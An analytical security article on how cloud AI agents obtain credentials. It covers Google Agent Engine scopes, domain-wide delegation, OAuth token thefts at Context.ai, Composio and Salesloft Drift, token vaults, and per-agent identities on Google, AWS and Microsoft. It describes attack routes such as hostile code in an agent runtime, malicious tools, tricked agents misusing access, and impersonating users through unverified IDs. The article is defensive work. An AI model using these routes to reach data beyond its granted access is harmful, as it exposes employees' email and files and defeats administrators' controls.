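Employees can share Drive folders and calendars with a service account's email address, just as they can share the Google Sheets file behind a BigQuery table. IAM policies don't record this access. Glean, which sells workplace AI agents, tells customers in *Set up Google Workspace service credential* to skip IAM roles for such an account and share the content with it directly. Unit 42 attributes the default agent's lack of access to missing "IAM permissions" for Workspace. That wording is imprecise and could lead a reviewer to look for this access in IAM policies.

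Some of Google's own products depend on sharing, which works for Google-managed service agents as well as for accounts that the customer creates. Google Cloud's *Use data ingestion with RAG Engine* explains how to load documents into a service that finds relevant passages for a model. To import a Drive folder, the customer finds the service agent's address on the IAM page and shares the folder with it as a Viewer.

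RAG Engine uses a different service agent from the one that agents on Agent Engine run as by default. But if the finance team shared its contracts folder with that default account, every agent in the project running as that account could read the contracts.

According to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, service accounts don't belong to a company's Workspace domain, so an employee who shares a document with everyone in the domain doesn't accidentally give them access. *Using OAuth 2.0 for Server to Server Applications*, an older Google guide, explains that a policy against sharing documents outside the domain also stops users from sharing them with service accounts.

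Gmail is different because a service account has no mailbox. As Glean notes, a service account can't use Gmail as itself, so a Gmail scope on the agent's own token doesn't give it access to any email. To read an employee's email, the agent needs a token for that employee, which it can get through the employee's consent or domain-wide delegation.

### Domain-wide delegation

A company that turns on domain-wide delegation lets a service account get access tokens for its Google Workspace users without their consent. Delegation also works for users in Cloud Identity, Google's service for managing accounts. The service account can act as any user, including a super administrator, and the company can't limit delegation to particular users.

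According to Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation*, a super administrator sets up delegation by entering the service account's numeric client ID and a list of scopes in the Workspace Admin console. If the company has turned on multi-party approval, a second super administrator must agree. The owner of a Google Cloud project can't turn on delegation without a super administrator.

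The list of scopes is the main limit on what the account can do. *Using domain-wide-delegation on Google Cloud without service account keys* (2022), a developer's blog post, gives the example of an account with delegation only for reading BigQuery. Even when that account acts as a super administrator, it can only read BigQuery data.

Once delegation is in place, a program gets a user's token in three steps:

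1. It writes a request that names the service account, the user and the scopes it wants.
2. It signs the request with the service account's private key, or asks IAM to sign it with a key that Google keeps.
3. It sends the signed request to Google, which returns a short-lived access token for the user.

This token is separate from the one that the metadata service gives the agent, and it has its own scopes. The Gmail scope that Unit 42 found on Agent Engine therefore does not affect delegation. If Google removed that scope, an agent with delegated access could still read email.

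A stolen access token for the service account isn't necessarily enough to use delegation, because the thief also needs the account's key or permission to have IAM sign the request. According to *Using domain-wide delegation without service account keys, Java edition* (2025), an application running as the account that has delegation can sign without a downloaded key only if that account has the Service Account Token Creator role on itself. The signing requirement does little to protect an agent built to use delegation, because the agent must already be able to sign, and so can anyone who controls it.

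The scopes listed in Glean's instructions allow such a service account to read users' Gmail and change their Drive files, documents, spreadsheets and calendars. The customer chooses one user for the agent to act as, but does so in Glean's settings, so Google would still let the service account act as anyone in the company. An attacker who stole its key could read everyone's email. Glean reduces this risk by keeping keys and tokens on its servers, where code in the agent can't read them. It also blocks the agent from deleting files or changing who can open them.

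Downloaded keys are especially dangerous in a project that uses Agent Engine's default identity. Somebody may have left a delegated account's key in one of the project's buckets, perhaps in a configuration file. An intruder in any agent on the default identity could read that file with the storage permissions Unit 42 found, then use the key to obtain users' tokens. The intruder could reach Gmail this way even if the agent's own token has no Gmail scope. Google's *Domain-wide delegation best practices* advises companies not to use keys for delegation at all, since IAM can do the signing.

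### Can a service agent have delegation?

Google documents delegation only for service accounts that the customer creates. The person setting it up finds the account's client ID in the project's list of service accounts. Service agents aren't in that list, and Google Cloud says customers can't access them directly. In the Google developer forum post *Vertex AI Search*, a customer who couldn't find a service agent's client ID asks Google whether the agent needs delegation.

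Customers have no documented way to give a service agent delegation, though Google doesn't explicitly rule it out. The default identity on Agent Engine is therefore unlikely to have it directly.

A service agent can still use delegation through another account, and Google's own instructions include an example. Google Cloud's *Sync people data from Google Workspace* explains how to make a company's staff directory searchable in Gemini Enterprise:

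1. The customer creates a service account.
2. The customer gives Gemini Enterprise's service agent the Service Account Token Creator role on that account.
3. A super administrator gives the account delegation, with a scope for reading the directory.

The service agent can then sign requests as the customer's account and obtain users' tokens. Misuse would do little damage here because the scope covers only the directory. If the super administrator had added a Gmail scope, the service agent could also read the whole company's email.

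An administrator could also give Agent Engine's default service agent the Token Creator role on a delegated account. Every agent with that identity could then act as any user within the delegated scopes, if the scopes on the service agent's token allowed calls to IAM. Granting the role on a whole project would extend this access to every delegated account there, which is one reason to follow Google's advice to keep delegated accounts in dedicated projects.

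The Ray token's role included permission to sign data with service accounts' keys. If the role had covered a delegated account, a Viewer might have used the cluster's shell to reach employees' email. The token's narrow scopes prevented this by blocking the signing request.

Moving an agent to a custom service account, as Google recommends, makes direct delegation possible because the customer owns the account. The move is still worthwhile, but the customer should not grant delegation to the account the agent runs as. Any other program that needs delegation should have its own account, and the agent's account should have no permission to sign on that account's behalf. Glean likewise tells customers to use separate accounts for shared files and for delegation.

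### Latent risk or effective boundary?

Unit 42 calls the broad scopes a "latent risk" and a "structural security weakness", and the missing permissions "an effective security boundary". These judgements are compatible, but how well each fits depends on the Workspace service.

The boundary is strong for Gmail because an agent's own token can't open anyone's mailbox, and delegation requires a super administrator and produces a different token. Removing the Gmail scope from Agent Engine would be sensible but would make little practical difference.

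This protection is weaker for Drive and Calendar because employees can grant access themselves. When someone shares a folder with the agent's account, the agent can read it immediately. Narrower scopes would add a second check, since the token would still be refused until somebody widened them. "Latent risk" is a fair description of the broader scopes because they do no harm until an employee shares something.

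In Google's defence, an employee who shares a folder with an agent probably wants the agent to read it, and a missing scope would only prevent that. But the employee may not realise that other agents use the same account. The employee may also grant Editor access when Viewer would be enough, in which case a read-only scope would stop an intruder from changing the files. Many agents never need Workspace, and for them the Drive and Calendar scopes only add risk.

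Unit 42 advises organisations to restrict OAuth scopes to the least privilege needed, but it also reports that customers can't do this on Agent Engine. They can instead control what employees share with agents' accounts, which accounts have delegation, and who can sign for those accounts.

### Has Google changed the scopes?

There is no public sign that Google has changed the scopes of the agent's own token. According to Unit 42, Google responded by clarifying its documentation and recommending custom service accounts, neither of which changes a token's scopes. Google's mid-2026 documentation explains how to choose an agent's identity and change its roles, but describes no setting for the scopes of the agent's own token. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* covers the newer per-agent identities, which have narrower default roles and tokens that work only in the agent's own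 runtime, but it doesn't list those tokens' scopes.

Customers should therefore assume that the broad scopes remain, possibly for custom service accounts too. They can check by deploying a harmless test agent and querying the metadata service, which returns the machine's scopes. Unit 42 found the scopes through the same service. A company that uses several kinds of identity should test each one, since Google could give them different scopes. If the Drive and Calendar scopes are gone, the agent can no longer use its own token to open files and calendars that employees have shared with it, but any delegation the company has set up will still work.

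## How users' OAuth grants expose workspaces through agent vendors

An employee can often let a vendor's agent read their email without an administrator setting up delegation. They sign up and approve the agent's request for access to their Google or Microsoft account. The vendor then holds a credential for that account, and an attacker who breaches the vendor may be able to use it.

### From the consent screen to a stored token

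Suppose someone in the finance team signs up for a vendor's agent that collects invoices from Gmail. The vendor has already registered its app with Google and received a client ID and a client secret, which identify the app. For apps that run on a web server, Google describes the rest of the process:

1. The vendor's site sends the employee's browser to a Google page, along with a list of the scopes the agent wants.
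2. The employee logs in to Google and approves the permissions.
3. Google returns an authorization code, which the vendor's server exchanges for an access token and a refresh token.
4. The vendor stores the refresh token, and the agent sends the access token with each request to Gmail.
5. When the access token expires, the vendor's server uses the refresh token to get another.

After the employee logs in once, the agent can keep reading email overnight or months later. A thief who copies the OAuth tokens can do the same, and multi-factor authentication won't stop them because they don't need to log in. Apps connect to Microsoft 365 and to Salesforce, a widely used customer database, in much the same way.

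A vendor with 10,000 users may hold 10,000 refresh tokens, so one intrusion can expose many otherwise unrelated companies. An intruder on the vendor's servers also has a good chance of finding the client secret, because the servers need it to use the tokens.

### What a password change ends

An employee who hears about a breach may change their password and assume this ends the vendor's access. According to Watson's *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (2026), the OAuth 2.0 standard has no rule on when refresh tokens expire, so each provider sets its own.

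| Event | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the refresh token | It expires after six months | It expires after 90 days by default |
| The user changes their password | The token stops working if it includes a mail scope | A vendor's server can keep using its token |
| The user or an administrator revokes the token | It stops working | It stops working |

Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* explains that changing a password revokes the access and refresh tokens of apps that use mail scopes. An agent that can read only Drive or Calendar keeps its access, and so does a program built on Apps Script, Google's scripting tool, even if it reads email. The six-month limit comes from Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), which summarises Google's list of reasons a token may stop working.

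Microsoft's rules for revoking refresh tokens depend on whether the app can keep a secret. An app on a vendor's server usually can, and Microsoft calls it a confidential client. Its refresh tokens keep working when the user changes a password or resets a forgotten one. An administrator's password reset revokes them if it's done in the Microsoft Entra or Microsoft 365 admin center, but not if it's done in the Azure portal. An administrator can make sure the tokens stop working by revoking all the user's refresh tokens directly.

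Microsoft also issues a new refresh token each time an app uses one, but it doesn't revoke the old one. A stolen copy can keep working after the vendor has switched to a newer token.

### Vercel and Context.ai, April 2026

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. In April 2026, it disclosed that an attacker had read some customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program loads when it runs, and they often include API keys and database passwords. Vercel (2026) gives this account of the attack:

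1. The attacker compromised Context.ai, an outside AI tool that a Vercel employee used.
2. With that access, the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account.
3. From there, the attacker got into the employee's Vercel account and then into one of Vercel's internal environments.
4. The attacker listed and decrypted environment variables that customers had not marked as sensitive.

Vercel doesn't say how many customers the incident affected. It first described them as a "limited subset" and later found a small number of additional accounts. It warned customers that deleting a project is not enough, because a stolen key still works at the service that issued it. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

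Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says that at least one Vercel employee had used a work account to sign up for the company's AI Office Suite, a consumer product whose agents could act in a user's other applications. Vercel itself had not bought the product. The employee granted "Allow All" permissions, and Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have permitted this. Vercel's bulletin doesn't address that point.

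Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment in March. It hired investigators, informed one affected customer and shut the environment down. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had also "likely" stolen users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down the environment would not have revoked tokens the intruder had already copied. Vercel believes the compromise of Context.ai's app may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations, and it published the app's ID so that Workspace administrators could look for it.

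#### What outsiders have added

Neither company's statement explains how the intruder got into Context.ai. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* reports a likely explanation from Hudson Rock, which studies stolen credentials. Hudson Rock found that password-stealing malware had infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026, when the employee was downloading cheats for the game Roblox. The stolen data included Google Workspace credentials and keys for developer tools.

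Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) originally dated the first compromise to June 2024, which would have given the attacker 22 months. On 21 April, Trend Micro corrected this to February 2026, about two months before the disclosure. It now lists the malware infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's bulletin as one of its sources. But Context.ai's statement of 19 April doesn't mention malware, so the evidence for the infection comes from Hudson Rock.

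Trend Micro also says that Vercel stored non-sensitive variables unencrypted, but Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said that the company encrypts all of them, and Vercel reports that the attacker decrypted them. The encryption evidently gave little protection against someone inside a system that could decrypt the variables on request.

Nobody has publicly explained how the attacker got from the employee's Workspace account into their Vercel account. The attacker may have found a password or a login link in the employee's email. It is also unclear when the stolen keys began to circulate. One customer reported that OpenAI warned them on 10 April about a leaked key, which the customer had stored only in Vercel. If that is right, at least one key had leaked at least nine days before Vercel told its customers.

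### Composio, May 2026

Composio connects agents to other applications. Developers who build agents on it don't have to write separate login processes for Gmail, GitHub and Slack, because Composio runs those processes and stores the users' tokens.

On 21 May 2026, Composio disclosed that an attacker had broken into its systems. According to Composio (2026), the attacker first got into an internal AI agent tool that monitored the company's systems and reported failing connections, then used it to reach the automated systems that repair those connections. The attacker then registered malicious tools and eventually ran code in the sandbox where Composio carries out agents' requests.

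Composio published a count of the connections whose credentials leaked:

| Service | Leaked connections |
|---|---|
| GitHub | 5,001 |
| Gmail | 12 |
| Strava | 5 |
| Jira | 2 |
| 22 others | 1 each |

The attacker reached 5,042 connections in total, including some of Composio's own test accounts. Composio says these were about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies it had between 1.4 and 2 million.

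The attacker probably also had access to a cache containing 5,241 Composio API keys, which developers' programs use to call the service. Kapoor (2026), in *The Composio Breach*, counts these keys as stolen and adds them to the GitHub tokens to get "10,242 doors". Composio says only that the keys may have leaked and that it revoked them as a precaution.

Kapoor and Composio also disagree about how the attacker first got in. Kapoor says the attack began with an employee's stolen Gmail token, which let the attacker intercept login links sent by email. Composio confirms that the attacker used some employees' Gmail tokens this way to enter auxiliary systems, but says the first point of entry was the monitoring tool. In both accounts, the attacker used email access to enter systems that had no OAuth connection to Gmail. Composio now advises companies to turn off login by emailed link for such systems.

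Some victims may never have heard of Composio. The agent product Hyperagent used Composio for its integrations, and Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports that the attack affected the GitHub tokens of a small number of its customers but did not affect its own systems. A company that reviews an agent vendor should therefore ask which other companies hold the vendor's tokens.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

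Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. It belongs to Salesloft, a sales software company, and can connect to Salesforce and to employees' email.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated the theft. Between March and June 2025, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded code from it. The attacker later got into Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.

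From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report for Google that the attacker then searched the data for AWS keys, passwords and credentials for Snowflake, a data warehouse. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable keys the attacker had already found, so customers had to find and replace any secrets in their Salesforce records. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

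Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Salesloft initially said, wrongly, that customers without the Salesforce integration were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read email in "a very small number" of Workspace accounts. As Larsen and colleagues explain, the attacker could not reach other accounts at the same companies, because each token covered only an account that someone had connected to Drift.

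### Comparing the three incidents

| | Vercel | Composio | Salesloft Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Context.ai's AWS environment | An internal monitoring agent, by Composio's account | Salesloft's GitHub account, then Drift's AWS environment |
| Stolen credentials | An employee's Google Workspace token, which led to customers' keys | Mostly GitHub OAuth tokens, and possibly API keys | OAuth tokens for Salesforce, Google Workspace and other services |
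| Reach | An undisclosed number of Vercel customers | 5,042 connections | More than 700 organisations, potentially |
| Time to revocation | Not public | Leaked connections "immediately"; API keys in two to three days | Salesforce tokens 12 days after first known use; Drift Email tokens about 19 days |

The number of stolen tokens is a poor guide to the damage. One Vercel employee's grant let an attacker reach the secrets of Vercel's customers, while many of the GitHub tokens stolen from Composio may have given access only to personal projects. Composio has not said what the attacker did with the GitHub tokens.

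The revocation times also start from different points. Composio's times start on the morning of 21 May, when the company believes the attacker was active. The Drift times start from the first known misuse, although the attacker had already been in Salesloft's systems for months. In Vercel's case, the attacker had the token by March, according to Trend Micro's timeline. The companies have not said when the token stopped working.

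Such thefts have continued. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) describes a June 2026 intrusion that affected the software company's third-party integrations. Like the Drift theft, the intrusion involved a compromised GitHub credential.

### Requiring an administrator's approval

A company can stop employees from connecting new apps on their own. Google Workspace administrators can restrict a service such as Calendar so that only apps they have configured for it can read its data. For Gmail, Drive and Chat, they can also restrict just the riskiest scopes, such as those for sending email or deleting files. According to Google's *Review & manage third-party app access requests*, when an employee tries an app that nobody has configured, Google blocks it by default and lets the employee ask for approval. The Vercel case suggests that companies should check their own settings rather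 than rely on this default.

Microsoft now requires approval by default for apps to access more kinds of data. In August 2025, it stopped employees from giving apps four broad permissions for files and sites, according to Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions* (2025). It then extended the restriction to 20 permissions for email, calendars and Teams. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) confirms this extension, which was due to be complete by late November. A 2026 Microsoft notice reproduced by itelio adds more permissions for contacts and tasks. A company that wrote its own consent policy has to make these changes itself.

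Approval would have helped most at Vercel, where an administrator would have seen a consumer app asking for broad access to a work account and could have refused. Approval would probably have made little difference to Drift's customers, many of whom had deliberately connected Drift to Salesforce for their sales operations. An administrator can judge whether a vendor should have access, but can't easily tell whether an attacker has already broken into the vendor's systems.

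For Composio's customers, most of the exposure was in GitHub, which Google's and Microsoft's settings don't control. A company would need to restrict apps in GitHub as well.

### Granting narrower access

Google advises developers to request each scope only when a feature needs it. For example, an app that can save events to a calendar should wait to request calendar access until the user presses the button to save one. This gives the user a clearer choice than a long list of scopes at the start, and users who don't use the feature don't have to grant the access.

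At Vercel, a grant limited to the documents the employee wanted help with might have kept the attacker out of the rest of the account. This is uncertain because nobody has said which permission the attacker used.

The Drift attacker exported customer support cases as well as sales records, and searched the cases for passwords and keys. A company that used Drift only to pass on sales enquiries could have denied it access to the cases. The sales records would still have leaked, but they probably contained fewer passwords than the cases did.

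Narrower GitHub access would have similarly reduced the harm from the Composio theft. One of the stolen tokens was Composio's own and gave access to its production code. The company temporarily took its dashboard offline while it obfuscated the code to make it harder for the attacker to search for further weaknesses.

A company can also restrict a token to certain network addresses. Salesloft publishes the addresses Drift connects from, and told customers to treat successful connections from any others as suspicious. The attacker connected from other addresses, including some on the anonymity network Tor. Customers who accepted Drift's tokens only from the published addresses would have blocked those connections, but this restriction would not stop an attacker who sent requests through Drift's own servers.

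### Revoking access

Salesloft could revoke every affected OAuth token at once by replacing the client keys that identified Drift to other services. It could not do this for connections that used API keys, so each customer had to revoke those keys at the service that had issued them.

Composio ran into the same difficulty. It revoked tokens for about 100 services and asked more than 50 providers to look for exposed credentials, but most users of API keys had to replace the keys themselves. It also could not revoke some OAuth tokens, which it says account for under 5% of connections. For example, Google refuses a vendor's request to revoke a token if a Workspace administrator approved the app for the company, so the administrator has to remove the app in the Workspace console. Companies should require administrator approval, but those that do must be ready to revoke access themselves.

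Disconnecting an agent in a vendor's settings may not revoke its OAuth token. In Composio's current service, deleting a connection stops calls through Composio, but by default it doesn't ask the provider to revoke the token, so a copy stolen earlier may keep working. The user should also remove the app in their Google, Microsoft or GitHub account.

Faster revocation might have prevented the Vercel breach. Context.ai found the intruder in March. If it had treated every stored token as stolen and revoked them all then, the attacker would have had less time to use them, or none. This would have caused little disruption, since users would only have had to reconnect their accounts and Context.ai was closing the product anyway.

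### Keeping tokens in a vault

A token vault stores users' tokens and adds them to an agent's requests after the agent has selected an action. For example, when an agent requests an invoice email, the vault attaches the user's token and calls Gmail, and the agent receives only the email. Google offers a vault for agents on its own platform, and several vendors sell one.

*Two questions every security review asks us* (O'Leary, 2026) describes how Composio was protecting users' tokens by September 2026. Each customer project has its own encryption key for its tokens, and a master key in Amazon's key management service encrypts the project keys. Composio decrypts a token for a single call, in a container that exists only for that call, and never returns the token to the agent or the developer's application.

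This design stops a hostile email from tricking the agent into revealing the token, because the agent never has it. The agent can still be tricked into misusing its access, which is known as the confused deputy problem, so O'Leary recommends giving each session only the tools it needs. Composio keeps full copies of requests and responses for up to a year unless the customer turns this off, so an intruder who couldn't get a token might still find email contents in the logs.

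All three attackers got the tokens from the vendors, and none is known to have done so by tricking a customer's agent. A vault helps against this kind of attack only if an intruder in one part of the vendor's systems can't retrieve every token from the vault. *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* (Posta, 2026) proposes ways to achieve this for the agentgateway software. In these designs, the master key never leaves the key management service, and in the strictest version a separate program must approve access before the vault can decrypt a token. Someone who takes over the vault's main controller then can't read every user's credentials.

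This separation might have kept the Drift attacker from copying tokens for hundreds of companies, depending on how much of Drift's AWS environment the attacker controlled. It might also have limited the loss at Context.ai. Composio is a harder case because the attacker ran code in the sandbox that carried out agents' requests, and the service has to use a readable token at some point in each request. Running each call in its own container should limit an intruder there to one token at a time. O'Leary doesn't say whether Composio already did this in May.

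Composio also lets customers keep the master key in their own cloud account. If a customer revokes the key, Composio can no longer decrypt the stored tokens, so the customer can cut off the vendor without waiting for it to act. Revoking the key doesn't affect tokens that a thief has already decrypted. The customer must still revoke those at Google, GitHub or whichever service issued them.

The setting that would have helped Vercel's customers most works in a similar way. It lets applications use a variable marked as sensitive but stops people from reading its value afterwards. The only variables that Vercel reports the attacker reading were unmarked. At the time, customers had to turn the setting on for each variable. Trend Micro argues that few people use a protection that requires this, and Vercel has since announced stronger defaults.

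## Identities and tokens designed for individual agents

A company can choose which identity its own agents use, though it can't redesign how its vendors store tokens. Agent Engine lets them use the default service agent, a custom service account, or a separate identity for each agent, which Google calls Agent Identity.

| | Default service agent | Custom service account | Agent Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
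| Agents that share it | Every agent in the project that keeps the default | As many as the customer attaches to it | One |
| Access before the customer grants anything | A Google-defined role on the whole project | None | Models, and the agent's own logs, metrics, conversations and memories |
| Does a stolen token work elsewhere? | Yes | Yes | No, unless the customer opts out |

A custom service account lets the customer decide what the account can read, which fixes the worst problem with the default account. But a team may attach the same account to several agents and keep adding roles until every agent works. Developers may also download a long-lived key for testing, and anyone with the Service Account Token Creator role on the account can obtain its tokens.

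Google Cloud says agent identities avoid these problems. By default, workloads don't share them, nobody can impersonate them, and developers can't create long-lived keys for them. However, only Agent Engine, Gemini Enterprise and Cloud Run support agent identities, so agents that run elsewhere on Google Cloud still need a service account.

AWS customers can use a generated execution role or write their own. Role manager, a feature AWS (2026) announced in August, reuses an existing role if the permissions match, so two agents could share one. For Lambda, AWS's service for running short functions, role manager attaches a policy that gives access to AWS services in general, though not to IAM, because AWS says it can't know in advance what the code will need. AWS's instructions for AgentCore don't list the permissions role manager grants an agent, so customers should check the role itself.

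Customers who write their own role should choose its name carefully. According to AWS, the ready-made BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess policy lets its holders pass AgentCore any role with "BedrockAgentCore" in its name. If a powerful role has such a name and AgentCore can assume it, everyone with that policy can deploy an agent that uses the role.

### One identifier for one agent

Agent Identity follows SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. Google builds each agent's identifier from the company's organisation number, the Google service, the project, the region and the agent's own resource ID. Administrators put this identifier in IAM policies in place of a service account's address.

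Developers have to request the identity when they create the agent. They can create an empty Agent Engine instance and add the code later, which lets an administrator set permissions before any code runs.

According to Google Cloud, each new identity comes with two roles, `aiplatform.agentDefaultAccess` and `aiplatform.agentContextEditor`. By default, the agent can call models and use its own logs, metrics, conversations, memories and code sandboxes. Google doesn't list storage buckets or BigQuery among these, so the invoice assistant should not be able to read invoices until someone grants it a role on the bucket.

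If a team deletes an agent and deploys an identical replacement, the replacement gets a new resource ID and therefore a new identity. An administrator has to grant its roles again, and the old grants stay in the policies until someone removes them. Updating the existing agent avoids this because the resource ID stays the same.

In November 2025, Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* recommended agent identity for test environments only. The feature also conflicted with a common organisation policy that restricts grants to the company's own domain. Google's current list of limitations includes neither point, so a company that rejected the feature then has reason to reconsider it.

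### What happens to a stolen token

Tokens for agent identities aren't bearer tokens, because Google ties each one to a certificate:

1. When the customer deploys the agent, Google gives it a certificate that is valid for 24 hours, and renews it automatically.
2. The agent's code requests an access token, and Google ties the token to the certificate.
3. The code calls a Google Cloud API over mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides prove their identity. The agent does this with the certificate's private key.
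4. Google checks that the token matches the certificate and that the agent has permission for the request.

When a request goes through Agent Gateway, Google's checkpoint for agent traffic, the agent also uses a method called DPoP to sign a proof that it holds the right key.

A thief who has only the token can't complete the third step. Google refuses the request with error 401 and the message "Context-Aware Access requirements are not met". A developer who copies the token to a laptop for debugging gets the same error. Granting the agent more roles won't fix the error, because the problem is where the request comes from.

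Customers can turn binding off for unusual cases, such as agents that have to share tokens, though Google strongly discourages it. The developer does this by setting the environment variable GOOGLE_API_PREVENT_AGENT_TOKEN_SHARING_FOR_GCP_SERVICES to False when creating the agent. The agent keeps its own identity and roles, but a copied token works from any computer until it expires. A developer might do this just to get rid of the 401 error, so deployment files are worth searching for this variable.

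Binding doesn't stop hostile code inside the runtime from using the token, because that code can make requests just as the agent's own code does. Even if the token had been bound, Unit 42's malicious tool could have read the project's files from inside the runtime and returned those instead of the token. The damage still depends on the agent's permissions.

Binding makes an intrusion easier to end, because a stolen token that works only inside the runtime should become useless when the agent is shut down. Google doesn't say whether code in the runtime can read the certificate's private key. If it can, an intruder might copy both the key and the token and use them elsewhere until they expire.

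A developer who can update an agent can add code that runs under its identity, even if, as Google states, nobody can impersonate that identity. XM Cyber's researchers did this with the default service agent. Neither they nor Unit 42 tested Agent Identity, so the evidence that binding works comes from Google's documentation.

### Credentials for services outside Google Cloud

An agent may also need a GitHub token or an API key for another company's service. In November 2025, Google told developers to keep such secrets in Secret Manager, its storage service for passwords and keys, and have the agent's code read them from there. Google has since added a vault called the Agent Identity auth manager. It stores API keys, app credentials and users' OAuth tokens, opens the consent page when a user must approve access, and lets the customer revoke that access. The agent logs in to the vault with its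 own identity, and IAM determines whether it may do so.

The vault keeps credentials out of the source code, but in the basic arrangement the agent still retrieves a key or token and calls the outside service itself. Hostile code could therefore copy the credential. Google describes binding only for Google Cloud tokens, so a copied GitHub token would probably work elsewhere.

For customers who also use Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise, the vault encrypts users' credentials and only the gateway decrypts them, so the agent never has a readable copy. As with Composio's vault, an intruder could still misuse the credentials through the gateway.

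### Limits that a later grant can't override

Google has three controls that still apply if someone gives an agent a role that is much too broad: deny policies, principal access boundaries and service perimeters.

Google Cloud gives a sample deny policy that applies to all agent identities in an organisation and describes it as stopping them from creating or deleting buckets. The sample denies permission to create IAM roles and delete buckets, so an agent could still create a bucket. It also identifies the agents in a different format from the other examples on the page. Customers should correct the sample before use, then check that a test agent can't delete an empty bucket.

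Google's example of a principal access boundary restricts agents to the resources in one folder. If the company restricts the invoice assistant to its finance folder, the assistant can't open a personnel bucket in another folder, even if someone later gives it a role on that bucket. The boundary doesn't narrow the assistant's roles inside the finance folder. Google's sample command attaches the boundary to every identity in the organisation, not just agents, so a customer who copies it unchanged could cut employees off from everything outside the folder.

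A service perimeter, which customers set up with VPC Service Controls, restricts requests and data that cross the edge of a group of projects. Suppose finance-archive is inside a perimeter and the company's agents run outside it. An administrator can write a rule that admits only the invoice assistant's identity. If somebody mistakenly gives the supplier-research agent a role on the archive, the perimeter still blocks that agent. The invoice assistant still needs a role on the archive, because the rule doesn't grant permissions.

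These controls don't help if an intruder uses the assistant for something it is allowed to do, such as reading invoices.

### Grants to every agent at once

Google also lets administrators grant a role to all Agent Engine agents in a project or organisation. It suggests doing this for common needs, such as logging and model access, and granting data access one agent at a time.

Such a grant is dangerous because it also covers agents created later. If an administrator lets all agents in the organisation read a bucket, anyone who can deploy an agent in any of the organisation's projects can deploy one that reads the bucket. The agents would have separate identities but the same access to the bucket, much as they would with the default service agent.

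Google's example may give agents too much access. It grants six roles to all agents in a project, including aiplatform.expressUser, which Google says gives access to models, sessions and memory. The command grants this role on the whole project, so each agent might be able to read the others' conversations and memories. A team can check by having one test agent request another's memories. If the request succeeds, the team should remove the project-wide grant and rely on the default roles, which Google says cover the agent's own data.

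### AWS keeps the agent's identity separate from its role

AgentCore Identity gives each agent a workload identity, a uniquely named entry in a directory. AWS's *Understanding workload identities* explains that agents keep this identity whether they use IAM roles for AWS resources or OAuth tokens for outside services. An agent therefore still reads storage with its execution role, and giving it a workload identity doesn't remove any wildcards from that role. The workload identity matters mainly when the agent needs a credential from AWS's token vault.

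AWS's *Securing AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* gives the example of an agent that adds a meeting to a user's Google calendar:

1. The user logs in to the company's application and gets a login token.
2. The agent sends this token to AgentCore Identity, which checks its signature and expiry date. It returns an agent token that identifies both the agent and the user.
3. The user approves the calendar access on Google's consent page. AgentCore Identity stores the resulting Google token in the vault under that agent and that user.
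4. The agent presents its agent token, receives the Google token from the vault, and calls Google Calendar.

According to AWS's *AgentCore Identity terminology*, only the agent and user who obtained a credential can retrieve it from the vault. This stops one agent from taking tokens that users granted to another. But the agent ultimately receives a readable Google token, so hostile code in the agent could copy the token and use it elsewhere.

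Customers can also write IAM policies that limit which agents may retrieve which credentials. The sample policies in AWS's *Scope down access to credential providers by workload identity* name the agent and the default vault, but not an individual provider such as Google. A customer who wants an agent to use only one provider should add that provider's name to the policy and test the result.

#### User IDs that AWS doesn't verify

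The vault's protection depends on AgentCore Identity correctly identifying the user. One of the service's functions, GetWorkloadAccessTokenForUserId, accepts any user ID the caller supplies, without proof that the user has logged in.

Suppose the company's application identifies employees to AgentCore this way, and the finance director has connected Gmail to the invoice assistant. Hostile code in the assistant could supply the director's ID, get an agent token and use it to take the director's Gmail token from the vault. The same could happen without hostile code if the application let users choose the ID, because an intern could enter the director's.

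AWS documents this behaviour and offers the function for development and for companies that maintain their own user IDs. For production, it recommends GetWorkloadAccessTokenForJWT, which checks a login token. It also recommends explicitly denying access to the unverified function wherever login tokens are always available. However, both BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess and the sample execution role that AWS publishes for agents in container images allow the unverified function. Customers who start from either one have to block the function themselves.

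Requiring a login token greatly reduces what hostile code can reach, because the code can then get credentials only for users whose login tokens it has. Usually that is the person using the agent at that moment.

### Microsoft puts many agents' credentials in one place

Entra ID is the identity service for Microsoft 365 and Azure. Its generally available Agent ID feature gives each agent its own account, called an agent identity. Customers create these accounts from a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent. A company might have one blueprint for its sales assistants and a separate agent identity for the assistant in each region.

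Agent identities have no credentials of their own. As Microsoft explains, the blueprint for each kind of agent holds the credentials and uses them to get tokens for each agent. An administrator can therefore stop every agent of one kind by disabling its blueprint. But anyone who can add a credential to the blueprint can act as all of those agents.

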